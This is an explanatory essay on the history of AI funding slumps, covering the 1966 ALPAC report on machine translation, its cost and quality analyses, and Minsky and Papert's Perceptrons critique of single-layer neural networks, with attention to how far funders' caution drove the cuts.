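# What caused past slumps in AI funding, and what part caution played

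## What an AI funding slump is and how its causes are judged

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for, and interest in, research on artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase dates from the 1980s. A 1984 conference panel popularized it, and writers later applied it to the 1970s as well. A funding slump is narrower. It is a marked, lasting fall in money for AI or for one line of AI research, whether from governments, companies or investors. Several such slumps have happened since the 1960s. People now cite them both for and against caution in releasing AI systems, often without saying what caused the slump or which kind of caution they mean.

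### What the research was

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying written rules to symbols, such as logical formulas or positions in a game. One early program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous work on logic (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, *A Brief History of AI*, 2022). Such programs try sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. With ten choices at every step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. This exponential growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion. To limit it, researchers used heuristics, rules of thumb that shortened the search but sometimes excluded the solution.

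A neural network is a system of simple connected units. Instead of following written rules, it learns from examples by changing the strengths of its connections until its outputs fit. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the most famous early one, the Perceptron, in the late 1950s with US Navy funding. By the 1980s AI textbooks had almost nothing on neural networks. Work on them continued under other names, much of it in engineering schools, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *Between the Booms*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM.

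An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, singles out two pioneering systems from Stanford. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. MYCIN, begun in 1972, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. To build such a program, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the experts, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake back through the rules to the one that needed changing. The MYCIN team kept its rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so other people could fill the empty program, or "shell", with rules from a different field. Companies sold such shells in the 1980s.

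### Who paid, and why the money was easy to cut

AI began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field under that name, and researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM did some of the earliest work. Funding grew from 1962, when ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department (later renamed DARPA), opened an office for computing. According to the National Research Council, the agency provided the bulk of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and required neither a formal competition nor specific results. Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, spent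 about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few set objectives.

Such generous funding left the field vulnerable to cuts. Haigh points to the concentration of the work in a few well-connected laboratories, the cost of the computers it needed, and above all the lack of any product that might have attracted other sponsors. A laboratory that lost ARPA's support in 1970 had few other sources of money. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research, had made few grants for computing research in the previous two decades. AI funding was also small compared with the rest of military spending on computing, which presumably made it easier to cut. Because the field depended on a few rich sponsors, researchers always had a reason to tell them that a great success was close.

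### The standard account of two winters

Most histories of AI describe two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987. Toosi and colleagues give a typical account. Media excitement and false predictions by experts led to disappointment, which led to funding cuts through two government reports, the American ALPAC report of 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973. The winter lasted until the 1980s. Toosi and colleagues also give technical reasons: early programs imitated human thinking when analyzing the task would have worked better, these programs solved toy problems with methods that could not scale to real ones even on faster computers, and the simplest neural networks could not represent some very simple functions. Expert systems then revived the field, but companies failed to keep their promises, and a second winter followed until the mid-1990s.

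That account is convenient but a little imprecise. For instance, Toosi and colleagues describe the two reports as aimed mostly at neural networks, but the ALPAC committee examined machine translation and Lighthill criticized robotics most harshly. Historians also dispute whether the first winter happened at all, since the AI research community kept growing through the 1970s.

The slump that began in the late 1980s is better established, but sources differ by about fifteen years on when it ended. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, ends it in the mid-1990s. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the lowest point in 1996, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue, and the first thaw in 1997, when Deep Blue won the rematch. Haigh, who looked at how often books mention artificial intelligence, calls it a two-decade slump in *How the AI Boom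 Went Bust*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, rescaled sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs to run from −10 to +10 and combined them. The combined chart showed a winter from 1995 to 2010, but they object that researchers were busy in those years trying to make the web readable by reasoning programs. The sixteen charts are also not all independent, since Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs from another in the set. Chess results, book mentions and these charts reflect AI's reputation but are poor guides to its funding.

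### Four explanations that overlap

Funders' prudence is reluctance to pay for work that has not shown results or a use. It can arise without a scandal or a broken promise. IBM helped found the field, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company became less interested.

A correction of hype is a fall in support after results fall short of promises. Garvey uses this mechanism to explain the history of American AI. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". The promises still attracted money from ARPA, and later promises were larger. The AI researcher Hans Moravec recalled that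 colleagues who had fallen short felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last, "so they promised more". Senator allows that a boom may instead fade slowly, without a crash, as people learn what the technology is good for.

Technical limits are things that the methods or computers of the time could not do, whatever the funding or publicity. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the most exact version of the explanation based on these limits. It distinguishes limits of representation (no setting of the system can express the task), computation (a solution may exist, but finding it takes far too long) and statistics (learning the task reliably would take an unrealistic number of examples). It defines a "winter regime" as one in which at least two of these limits apply to an approach at once under realistic budgets of data and computing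 power. The paper presents the limits as necessary for the winters, but never as sufficient. The explanation is weakest on timing. Several of the paper's key theorems date from 1982 or later, so funders in 1973 could see only disappointing programs. The combinatorial explosion was also just as severe in 1965, when money was plentiful, as in 1975.

A fourth possible cause, which the standard account often leaves out, is a change in policy or markets unrelated to AI's merits. In 1969 the US Congress, worried about military influence over universities, restricted what basic research the Pentagon could support. In the 1980s general budget cuts under President Reagan squeezed DARPA's computing programme, and cheaper general-purpose machines took the market from makers of specialised AI computers. According to the summary in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler traced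 the AI winter of the 1980s to three conditions acting together, one of which was a fall in US government funding in the 1970s, years before the crash.

It helps to separate a trigger, the event that sets off a cut, from the underlying cause, the conditions without which the cut would not have happened. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model of boom and bust in which suppliers rush to meet demand, overshoot, and leave the market more fragile after every cycle. In such a market, disillusionment, a regulatory shock or a technical standstill could each trigger a collapse, and people would blame whichever came first.

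In practice the four explanations overlap. A technical limit leads to a slump only if someone has promised more than the technology can do or someone stops paying. DARPA's speech research shows how much depends on the decision to stop paying. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a computer system that could understand continuous speech. When it ended, managers and researchers disagreed about whether the best system had met the goals, partly because nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. DARPA dropped the planned second phase, while IBM and other companies facing the same problem kept investing. It is even harder to tell whether a funder made cuts out of prudence or to correct for hype, because the cuts look the same in a budget table. That depends on whether the funder had ever believed the promises, which only letters, minutes and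 reports can establish.

### Three things that people mean by caution

One kind of caution is funders' care with money. For example, the Rockefeller officials who doubted the Dartmouth proposal in 1955 pressed its organisers to widen the list of participants before approving a modest grant.

Deployment caution means holding back the use or release of a system because it might do harm. A hospital is cautious in this sense if it doesn't use a diagnosis program on patients until someone has shown that the program is safe, even if the hospital keeps funding the research.

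Restraint in claims means promising no more than the evidence supports. The director of DARPA's computing office wanted the speech project to handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. The office's advisers, including Newell, instead recommended a target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

Only deployment caution bears directly on the current argument about releasing AI systems, and it could either reduce funding or protect it. An unreleased system earns no money and gives no evidence of its value, so prudent funders may lose patience with it. Senator describes the opposite danger, in which companies racing one another release systems whose risks they do not understand, causing a disaster that leads to heavy regulation and a loss of funding. The historical record is needed to tell which of these has happened.

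### Questions to put to each case

Five questions help to sort the explanations.

1. Who cut the money? A research council, a company and a venture investor have different reasons, and a fall at one agency may need no explanation that covers the whole field.
2. What reason do the documents of the time give? An official reason can be a pretext, but it is at least free of hindsight.
3. Did the decline begin before the supposed trigger? A critical report can deepen a fall that is already under way. It cannot have started it.
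4. Did similar work elsewhere keep its money? In South Korea both funding for AI and publications on it rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Haigh notes, while the American boom was collapsing. Limits in the methods would have applied in Seoul too.
5. Does fear of harm appear in the record, and harm from what? Americans in the early 1960s worried a great deal about machines taking jobs: a government bibliography listed over 800 publications on automation and related changes from 1956 to 1963. By Garvey's account that fear was fading by the late 1960s, before ARPA began to cut. The worry behind the 1969 law was about soldiers on campus, and it would have been the same had the Pentagon been paying for chemistry.

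### The evidence and its biases

Funders' own papers are the best source for their motives, but historians of AI have made little use of them. The National Research Council acknowledges this of most earlier histories and of its own, which relies largely on published accounts and interviews. Letters between researchers and agencies provide some of the missing evidence. In one, from a file dated March 1977, McCarthy (1977), the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, offered to continue a project with $300,000 from ARPA. He had originally budgeted $566,000, and the agency's revised budget was $200,000. He hoped to find other support, especially from the National Science Foundation. Such a letter shows the size of one project's shortfall but not of a national decline.

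Memoirs are more plentiful and more slanted. Insiders wrote most of the histories of AI, and the people most likely to write memoirs came from the few elite laboratories that felt any slowdown at DARPA most. In an account published in 1993, Moravec recalled that contracts of two million dollars a year were cut "to almost nothing". The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for the three main university centres did not "even diminish much". Both statements could be true if the cuts fell on particular contracts, but someone who read only the memoir would imagine a much larger overall cut.

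AI budget figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on what is counted as AI. The National Research Council reprints US federal figures for 1984 to 1988 with and without Strategic Computing, DARPA's large programme of military computing and AI. Between 1987 and 1988, funding fell from $165 million to $159 million if the programme is excluded, but rose from $257 million to $274 million if it is included. The council calls budget categories for programmes of this sort "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence".

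When budget figures are missing, historians use proxies such as membership of professional societies, attendance at conferences, and the frequency of the words "artificial intelligence" in books. These cover far more people than a memoir does. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its low only around 1999. But membership and attendance measure interest, which can grow while grants shrink, and word counts track a label whose meaning has shifted. ARPA classed its speech research of the 1970s as AI, while IBM did not use the term for its own. In the 1990s and 2000s, neural network researchers called their work machine learning, and their main conference, founded in 1987, had far outgrown the leading American AI meeting by the 2010s. A decline in the use of "artificial intelligence" over those years therefore partly reflects work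 that continued under another name.

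## Machine translation and the ALPAC report, 1954–1966

The standard account of the first AI winter starts with machine translation. US agencies funded about a decade of research on using computers to translate text, mostly from Russian into English. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences published *Language and Machines*, usually called the ALPAC report after the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which wrote it. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. The report's argument, which runs to 34 pages and twenty appendices, is largely about what translation cost and who needed it.

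### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM, and the linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, according to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004). Newspapers mentioned more than 60 sentences, of which Garvin later published 49. Most were about organic chemistry, such as one on making starch from potatoes.

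Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and numerical codes that determined which rule the program applied and what it looked for in the neighbouring words. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*. The code 110 on *mayor* made the program look back for the code 21. When it found that code on *gyeneral*, it printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule chose between "angle" and "coal" for the stem *ugl-* by checking whether the ending was *-a* or *-ya*.

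The rules checked only adjacent items, and the sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. With a larger dictionary, the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. The sentences on general subjects, which reporters liked best, depended on entries the team had written for the occasion.

Dostert forecast that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact". He also warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* shows that journalists copied the forecast word for word from IBM's press release. Rival research groups disliked both the publicity and the method, and would not have held a demonstration so early.

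Government money came more slowly than is usually said. Georgetown got no government grant until June 1956. Soviet researchers had their own prototype by then, and people at the time thought Soviet interest had prompted the grant. Hutchins writes that the funds really came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The National Academy of Sciences' published accounts list $65,000 from the CIA and $35,000 from the National Science Foundation. The Air Force became the largest sponsor, with $400,000 in fiscal year 1956 and $1.5 million in 1959. The demonstration helped make the field look worth funding, but Cold War rivalry probably did at least as much.

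### A committee with a practical test

By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were all paying for this work and wanted advice on it. The Academy formed the committee at their request in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, like the Lighthill report on British AI seven years later, was an outside review for funders. Two members had done machine translation research and, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with its progress. The others were an AI researcher, a psychologist and two linguists, one of whom soon resigned.

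The committee first set out two grounds that could justify the spending. Research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could clearly promise early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. Because the sponsors had funded machine translation mostly for practical reasons, the committee judged it only on the second ground and reserved the first for linguistics.

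The ALPAC report found little unmet need for translation. In a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent of the papers were in English, and studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. About 500 more were looking for work through the Washington employment office, which had no request for a full-time translator. The committee also followed up with 45 information centres that had complained of a lack of translators. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly repeated the complaint, and seven of those nine said that they lacked authorised posts, a problem that research on computers could not fix.

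The committee had also met no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation. It estimated that all translation in the United States cost roughly $22 million a year, and was "puzzled" that agencies wanted to spend large sums mechanising a depressed trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

This part of the argument has a gap because the committee measured need at existing prices. It dismissed the heavy demand for one free translation programme, reasoning that people always want more of what is free. But people might have read very cheap machine translations of Russian material that nobody would have paid a human to translate.

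### Speed and cost

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran a system that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day. People then corrected the output, a step called post-editing. ALPAC compared this system with human translators.

| Service | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force division, its own translators | $40 | no figure |
| Air Force division, machine output with post-editing | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
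| Air Force division, outside contractors | $33 | 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages, 30 days for 100 |

The often-quoted contrast between 109 days and 15 compares an average over all documents with a guarantee for 50 pages. For a document of average length, about 8,000 words, the formula for the division's human contractors gives roughly 75 days. A fairer comparison is therefore 109 days against 75, which still favours the humans. The machine system's delays came from correcting the text, combining it with its figures and equations, and waiting in queues between steps, rather than from the computer, which produced about 7,600 words an hour.

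Correcting machine translations did not save labour either. The committee had 23 translators translate one passage and correct a machine version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators worked 34 percent slower when correcting, while the four slowest worked 37 percent faster.

### Carroll's experiment on quality

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so the committee's psychologist, John Carroll of Harvard, set out to develop one. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, compared six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics: one published human translation, two rapid human translations, and three machine translations. He chose 144 sentences, drawing 36 at random from each of four passages. Every rater judged all 144 in random order and without context, seeing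 each in only one of the six versions. Eighteen raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian, and another 18 read Russian well.

Raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear), and timed themselves with a stopwatch. To measure fidelity, Carroll then had them read the original, or in the students' case a careful English version of it, and score how much it added to the translation. If the original added a great deal, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

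The students gave the three human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility. The machine translations got 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that the general idea became clear "only after considerable study". The translations ranked in almost the same order for fidelity. However, the best machine-translated sentences scored higher than the worst human-translated ones.

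One example shows why the machine translations were hard to read. The original sentence is a question: what degree of automation allows us to call a mechanism an automaton? One program printed several possible meanings and left the reader to choose, so its version began "Any/which/some/what degree/power of the automation gives". Students needed about 25 seconds for that sentence and under six for the human translation that took them the least time. Over the whole experiment, machine sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human ones.

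### The break-even calculation

Unedited machine output was cheap to produce, but every reader then paid for it in time. In its ninth appendix the committee put this trade-off into a formula for the saving *S*, in dollars per 1,000 words:

*S = Cₕ − Cₘ − W × N × (Tₘ − Tₕ)*

*Cₕ* and *Cₘ* are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *Tₘ* and *Tₕ* are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation. The committee used $21.60 for human translation (the price of the Joint Publications Research Service), $7.63 for machine translation and $10 for the reader's hour. It set the reading time for human translation at 0.08 hours and, following Carroll, doubled this to 0.16 for machine output. The formula then becomes *S* = 13.97 − 0.80*N*.

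With one reader the machine saves $13.17 per 1,000 words. With 20 readers it loses $2.03. Setting *S* to zero gives the break-even number of readers:

*N = (Cₕ − Cₘ) / (W × (Tₘ − Tₕ)) = 13.97 / 0.80 ≈ 17.5*

Hutchins rounds this up to 20. The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Assumptions | Human translation is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| The committee's own figures | 17 readers |
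| The same, with reading time also counted per 1,000 Russian words | 12 readers |
| Human translation at the Air Force contractors' price of $32.94 | 31 readers |
| Machine output only 21 percent slower to read | 83 readers |
| 21 percent slower, with reading time per 1,000 Russian words | 61 readers |

The second row corrects a mistake that favoured machine translation. The costs were for 1,000 Russian words, which translate into about 1,350 English words, but the reading times were for 1,000 English words.

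The 21 percent figure comes from an American Institutes for Research study that the committee cited elsewhere in its report but left out of this calculation. That study timed people reading documents. Carroll timed raters as they read isolated sentences and chose a score for each, so the doubling he found is a weaker guide to how long analysts would take at work.

The committee's conclusion holds under all of these changes if its figure for readers is right. At one agency, about 90 percent of translations went out in 175 copies, more than any threshold in the table. But the number of copies may overstate the number of readers, and the committee itself wanted a study of translations that nobody read. If only a third of the copies were read, machine output would have done slightly better under the assumptions in the last row.

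### The advice and the collapse

The committee recommended that agencies fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. It also recommended spending to improve human translation, including better reference works, faster production and computer-made glossaries. It praised a West German military agency where a computer printed a list of technical terms for each text. In a small test there, translators without such a list took 66 percent longer on average.

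Some at the Academy feared that funders would read only the negative half of the report. They asked Pierce for a statement on computational linguistics. Harvey Brooks, chair of the Academy's committee on science policy, forwarded it in a July 1966 letter printed at the front of the report. Pierce wanted $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres, preferably from the National Science Foundation. That was more than the government's average yearly spending on machine translation. If the agencies had followed the advice in full, the money would have moved to different work without shrinking.

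Hutchins holds that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the whole idea was hopeless. Research continued in Europe and Japan, where the same technical limits applied.

Some of the decline came before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, received no funding after 1963. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to just over $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. The National Science Foundation still made about $1.5 million in new awards in 1964, according to the committee's list. The report plausibly turned these uneven cuts into a general withdrawal of funding. A few projects continued, at Wayne State University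 until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

The famous figure of $20 million also needs correcting, because it covers more than machine translation research. The committee's total was $19.8 million over about ten years, for machine translation "and closely related subjects". It included $1.36 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that even people at the time did not regard as directly about translation, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $59,000 for the committee itself. Hutchins also estimates that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million may have gone on computer equipment. He puts actual US spending on machine translation research nearer $12–13 million, which is still a large sum, and agrees that the return on it was poor.

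### How fair the verdict was

Hutchins agrees with the committee about the quality of the output. His main complaint is that it considered only translation from Russian for American scientists and government agencies, and ignored what businesses in an increasingly international economy might want. This criticism of the committee's advice is only partly fair, because the committee was advising the agencies that had paid for the work. It applies better to the people who then treated a finding about one government's Russian documents as a judgement on all machine translation.

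He also objects to the committee's evidence. The committee printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and said the older ones read better. But the team had built the 1954 program around its sentences, while the later systems had to translate general text for which nobody had prepared their dictionaries. The committee did not mention that two of the four systems were still experimental. The comparison therefore can't measure progress, though it does show how misleading the demonstration had been. The case against machine translation didn't depend on this comparison, since Carroll's experiment and the cost figures also supported that case.

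### Prudence about money, and no sign of fear of harm

The ALPAC report is a clear case of funders' prudence. The sponsors asked whether a practical programme was worth its funding, and the committee told them it wasn't. Technical limits were part of the reason, but the committee did not consider them sufficient. It wrote, "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need". The report also corrected earlier hype. Hutchins thinks the 1954 demonstration made sponsors more generous and less questioning than they should have been, which made disappointment inevitable. More restrained claims at the time might have brought in less money at first but led to a smaller drop in funding later.

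Caution about deployment is harder to find. The committee never discussed the damage that errors could in principle have done in translations of Soviet research for military and intelligence readers. It did complain that unedited output was "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong", but it made the same complaint, to a lesser degree, about output that people had corrected. Human translators could mislead as well. In one of Carroll's examples, the original Russian says that by no means every machine is an automaton, but the published human translation was "each machine is far from being called an automaton". One of the machine translations kept the meaning better.

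The break-even formula includes the cost of the extra time readers spend on raw machine output, but not the cost of what they misunderstand. In the study by the American Institutes for Research, comprehension of physics texts was 29 percent lower among readers of raw machine output than among readers of human translation.

The committee came closest to caution about deployment when it objected to machine output being "inflicted on users in any operational manner". But its condition for allowing this was conclusive proof of savings, not of safety. It called unedited output "regressive and unkind to readers". It objected to the Air Force's system, which was already in daily use, on the grounds that the Joint Publications Research Service could do the same work faster for less than half the price.

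## Neural networks and the book Perceptrons, 1958–1980s

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of the simplest neural networks. In the standard account, repeated in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), the book set off the first AI winter and reduced funding for neural network research, much as the ALPAC report did for machine translation. The book's mathematics was right, but the dates fit this account less well, because two of the three main American neural network groups had moved to other work by about 1966.

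### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt and his colleagues built the Mark I perceptron at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes a machine that filled a room. A "retina" of 400 light sensors fed 512 association units through fixed, random wiring. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections to the response units could change, and each of these was a dial turned by a small motor.

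A response unit is a threshold unit. It multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold *θ*. Firing counts as an output of 1, and not firing as 0. To train the unit, someone shows the machine a pattern, compares the output *o* with the correct answer *t*, and changes each weight by

*Δwᵢ = η(t − o)xᵢ*

where *η* is a small fixed step. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the weights on its active inputs go up. If it fired wrongly, they go down.

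Rosenblatt's main theoretical result was that this rule always succeeds in a finite number of steps if some setting of the weights can do the task. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed it at first. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reproduce a 1962 proof that also limits the number of mistakes. In the proof, each example is a point at most *R* from the origin, and some boundary separates the two classes with a gap of at least *γ* on either side. Each correction moves the weights at least *γ* in the direction of a right answer, so *T* corrections move them at least *Tγ*. But the weights, taken together as one arrow, have a length of at most *R*√*T*, because the unit makes a correction only when the arrow points the wrong way for the current example. So *Tγ* ≤ *R*√*T*, which gives *T* ≤ (*R*/*γ*)². If *R* is ten times *γ*, the unit makes at most 100 mistakes.

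### The Navy's announcement

The Office of Naval Research paid for the project and announced it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of the field in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

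The demonstration showed much less than that. A perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on the retina, regardless of shape. If the Navy had mixed triangles with squares of about the same size on both sides of the field, the machine could not have told them apart.

Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a headline about a Frankenstein monster. He was partly to blame, because he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas. Marshall Yovits, who funded him at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the Navy welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs public support. Rosenblatt was far more restrained in his technical writing. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate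 a figure from its background. A funder who read it would have known the machine's main weaknesses seven years before *Perceptrons* appeared.

### What a single unit cannot compute

Exclusive-or is the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. For a single threshold unit, each of the four input combinations sets a condition on the weights and the threshold.

| *x₁* | *x₂* | Should the unit fire? | Condition |
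|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 < *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | yes | *w₁* ≥ *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | yes | *w₂* ≥ *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | no | *w₁* + *w₂* < *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* ≥ 2*θ*. The first condition makes *θ* positive, so 2*θ* is greater than *θ*, and *w₁* + *w₂* must be too. But the last condition requires *w₁* + *w₂* to be less than *θ*. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training, so a single unit can get at most three cases right. A single unit can compute "and", which means firing only when both inputs are on, with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5.

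A machine like the Mark I could have computed exclusive-or. An association unit connected to both inputs can detect when both are on, and a strong negative weight from that unit then cancels the wrong answer. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the retina an association unit must be connected to as the retina grows. In the Mark I, each unit could be connected to at most 40 of the 400 points.

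Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd or even, only if at least one association unit sees the entire retina. Exclusive-or is the two-point case of parity. A unit that sees the entire retina defeats the purpose of the design, which was to reach a judgement by combining many small, local observations.

Connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all one piece, has a similar problem. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would need input from many hundreds of points each. Minsky and Papert gave a simple argument, based on the same contradiction as exclusive-or, for perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a certain change at either end joins the pieces, but both changes together leave it in two pieces. No unit takes input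 from both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. If either change alone raises the total enough for the machine to output "connected", both together raise it further, and the machine wrongly gives the same output.

An ordinary computer program can determine parity and connectedness with little memory. The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see them at a glance either. The book's cover showed two patterns that readers could hardly tell apart, though only one was connected. Block's reply was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human sight, but it was less useful to a sponsor who wanted a machine to read photographs.

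### Networks with several layers

All these proofs concern machines with one layer of adjustable connections. Researchers already knew that adding layers removed the limit. For example, a network can compute exclusive-or if both inputs feed the output unit with weights of 1, and a hidden unit that fires only when both inputs are on feeds it with a weight of −2. With a threshold of 0.5, the output unit fires only when exactly one input is on.

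Minsky and Papert based their doubts about networks with several layers on an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", not on a theorem. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement, and allowed that someone might find a good learning theorem for such networks. Block objected that they had treated the simplest perceptron as the final structure, when its supporters saw it as a first step.

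Researchers lacked a way to train the extra layers. When a network with one adjustable layer makes a mistake, the learning rule shows which weights to change, but with two adjustable layers the error could come from either. Threshold units make the source harder to trace because their output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to an earlier weight usually has no effect on the answer and doesn't show which direction to adjust it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University could train a first layer when the second was fixed, by adjusting whichever unit needed the least change to correct the answer, but they had no general rule for training both layers together. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

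Backpropagation, the method that revived the field, generalised Widrow's single-layer rule. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. It uses units whose output rises smoothly, so each weight's share of the error can be calculated using calculus, working backwards from the output one layer at a time.

Hardware was a second obstacle. Widrow's largest machine of the early 1960s had 1,000 adjustable weights. Rosenblatt called the Mark I's motors and wiring panel "intolerable solutions for very large systems".

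### Who left, and when

Widrow's group stopped working on neural networks around 1965. They had found that a single trainable unit, with its threshold removed, worked very well in radio antennas, where it learned to reduce interference. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same learning rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period, mainly with money from the US Army. The contracts ran from 1960 to January 1966. Rosen recalled that funds were running out and each small advance was harder than the last. The group hired one of Minsky's students, learned the programming language used in symbolic AI, and won ARPA money for a mobile robot called Shakey.

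Only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons when the book came out. Rosenblatt was building one that would see, hear and speak when he died in a sailing accident in July 1971.

The book therefore can't have started the decline, but its arguments may have contributed. Minsky had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and in a 1961 paper he doubted that randomly wired perceptrons could ever recognise a figure made of two separate parts. He also advised the Stanford Research Institute a couple of times. Even so, the researchers who left mostly blamed the lack of an efficient way to train several layers. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Minos, gave Discover magazine the same explanation. Olazaran interviewed Widrow and Rosen in 1989, after backpropagation had made neural networks fashionable again, when it was flattering to remember having lacked only a training method.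 But a 1961 review and Nilsson's 1965 book both describe the same problem, so the explanation was not invented in hindsight.

Olazaran prefers a social explanation. He argues that the dispute ended when symbolic AI had the sponsors, the computers and the institutions, and that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case compelled anyone to reject neural networks as a whole. He is right about the logic, since their intuition about networks with several layers is weak evidence. But his interviews suggest that technical failure played a larger role than his explanation gives it. Widrow stopped several years before the dispute was settled because he could not make his networks learn.

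The book probably prolonged the slump after 1969. Minsky boasted in 1981 that it had stopped papers on perceptrons, and that no significant one had appeared for ten years. Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, also recalled with some bitterness the book's dampening effect.

### The money

Rivalry over funding was one motive for writing *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines although the work seemed to be going nowhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that seeing funds and effort wasted on misguided applications partly motivated the book.

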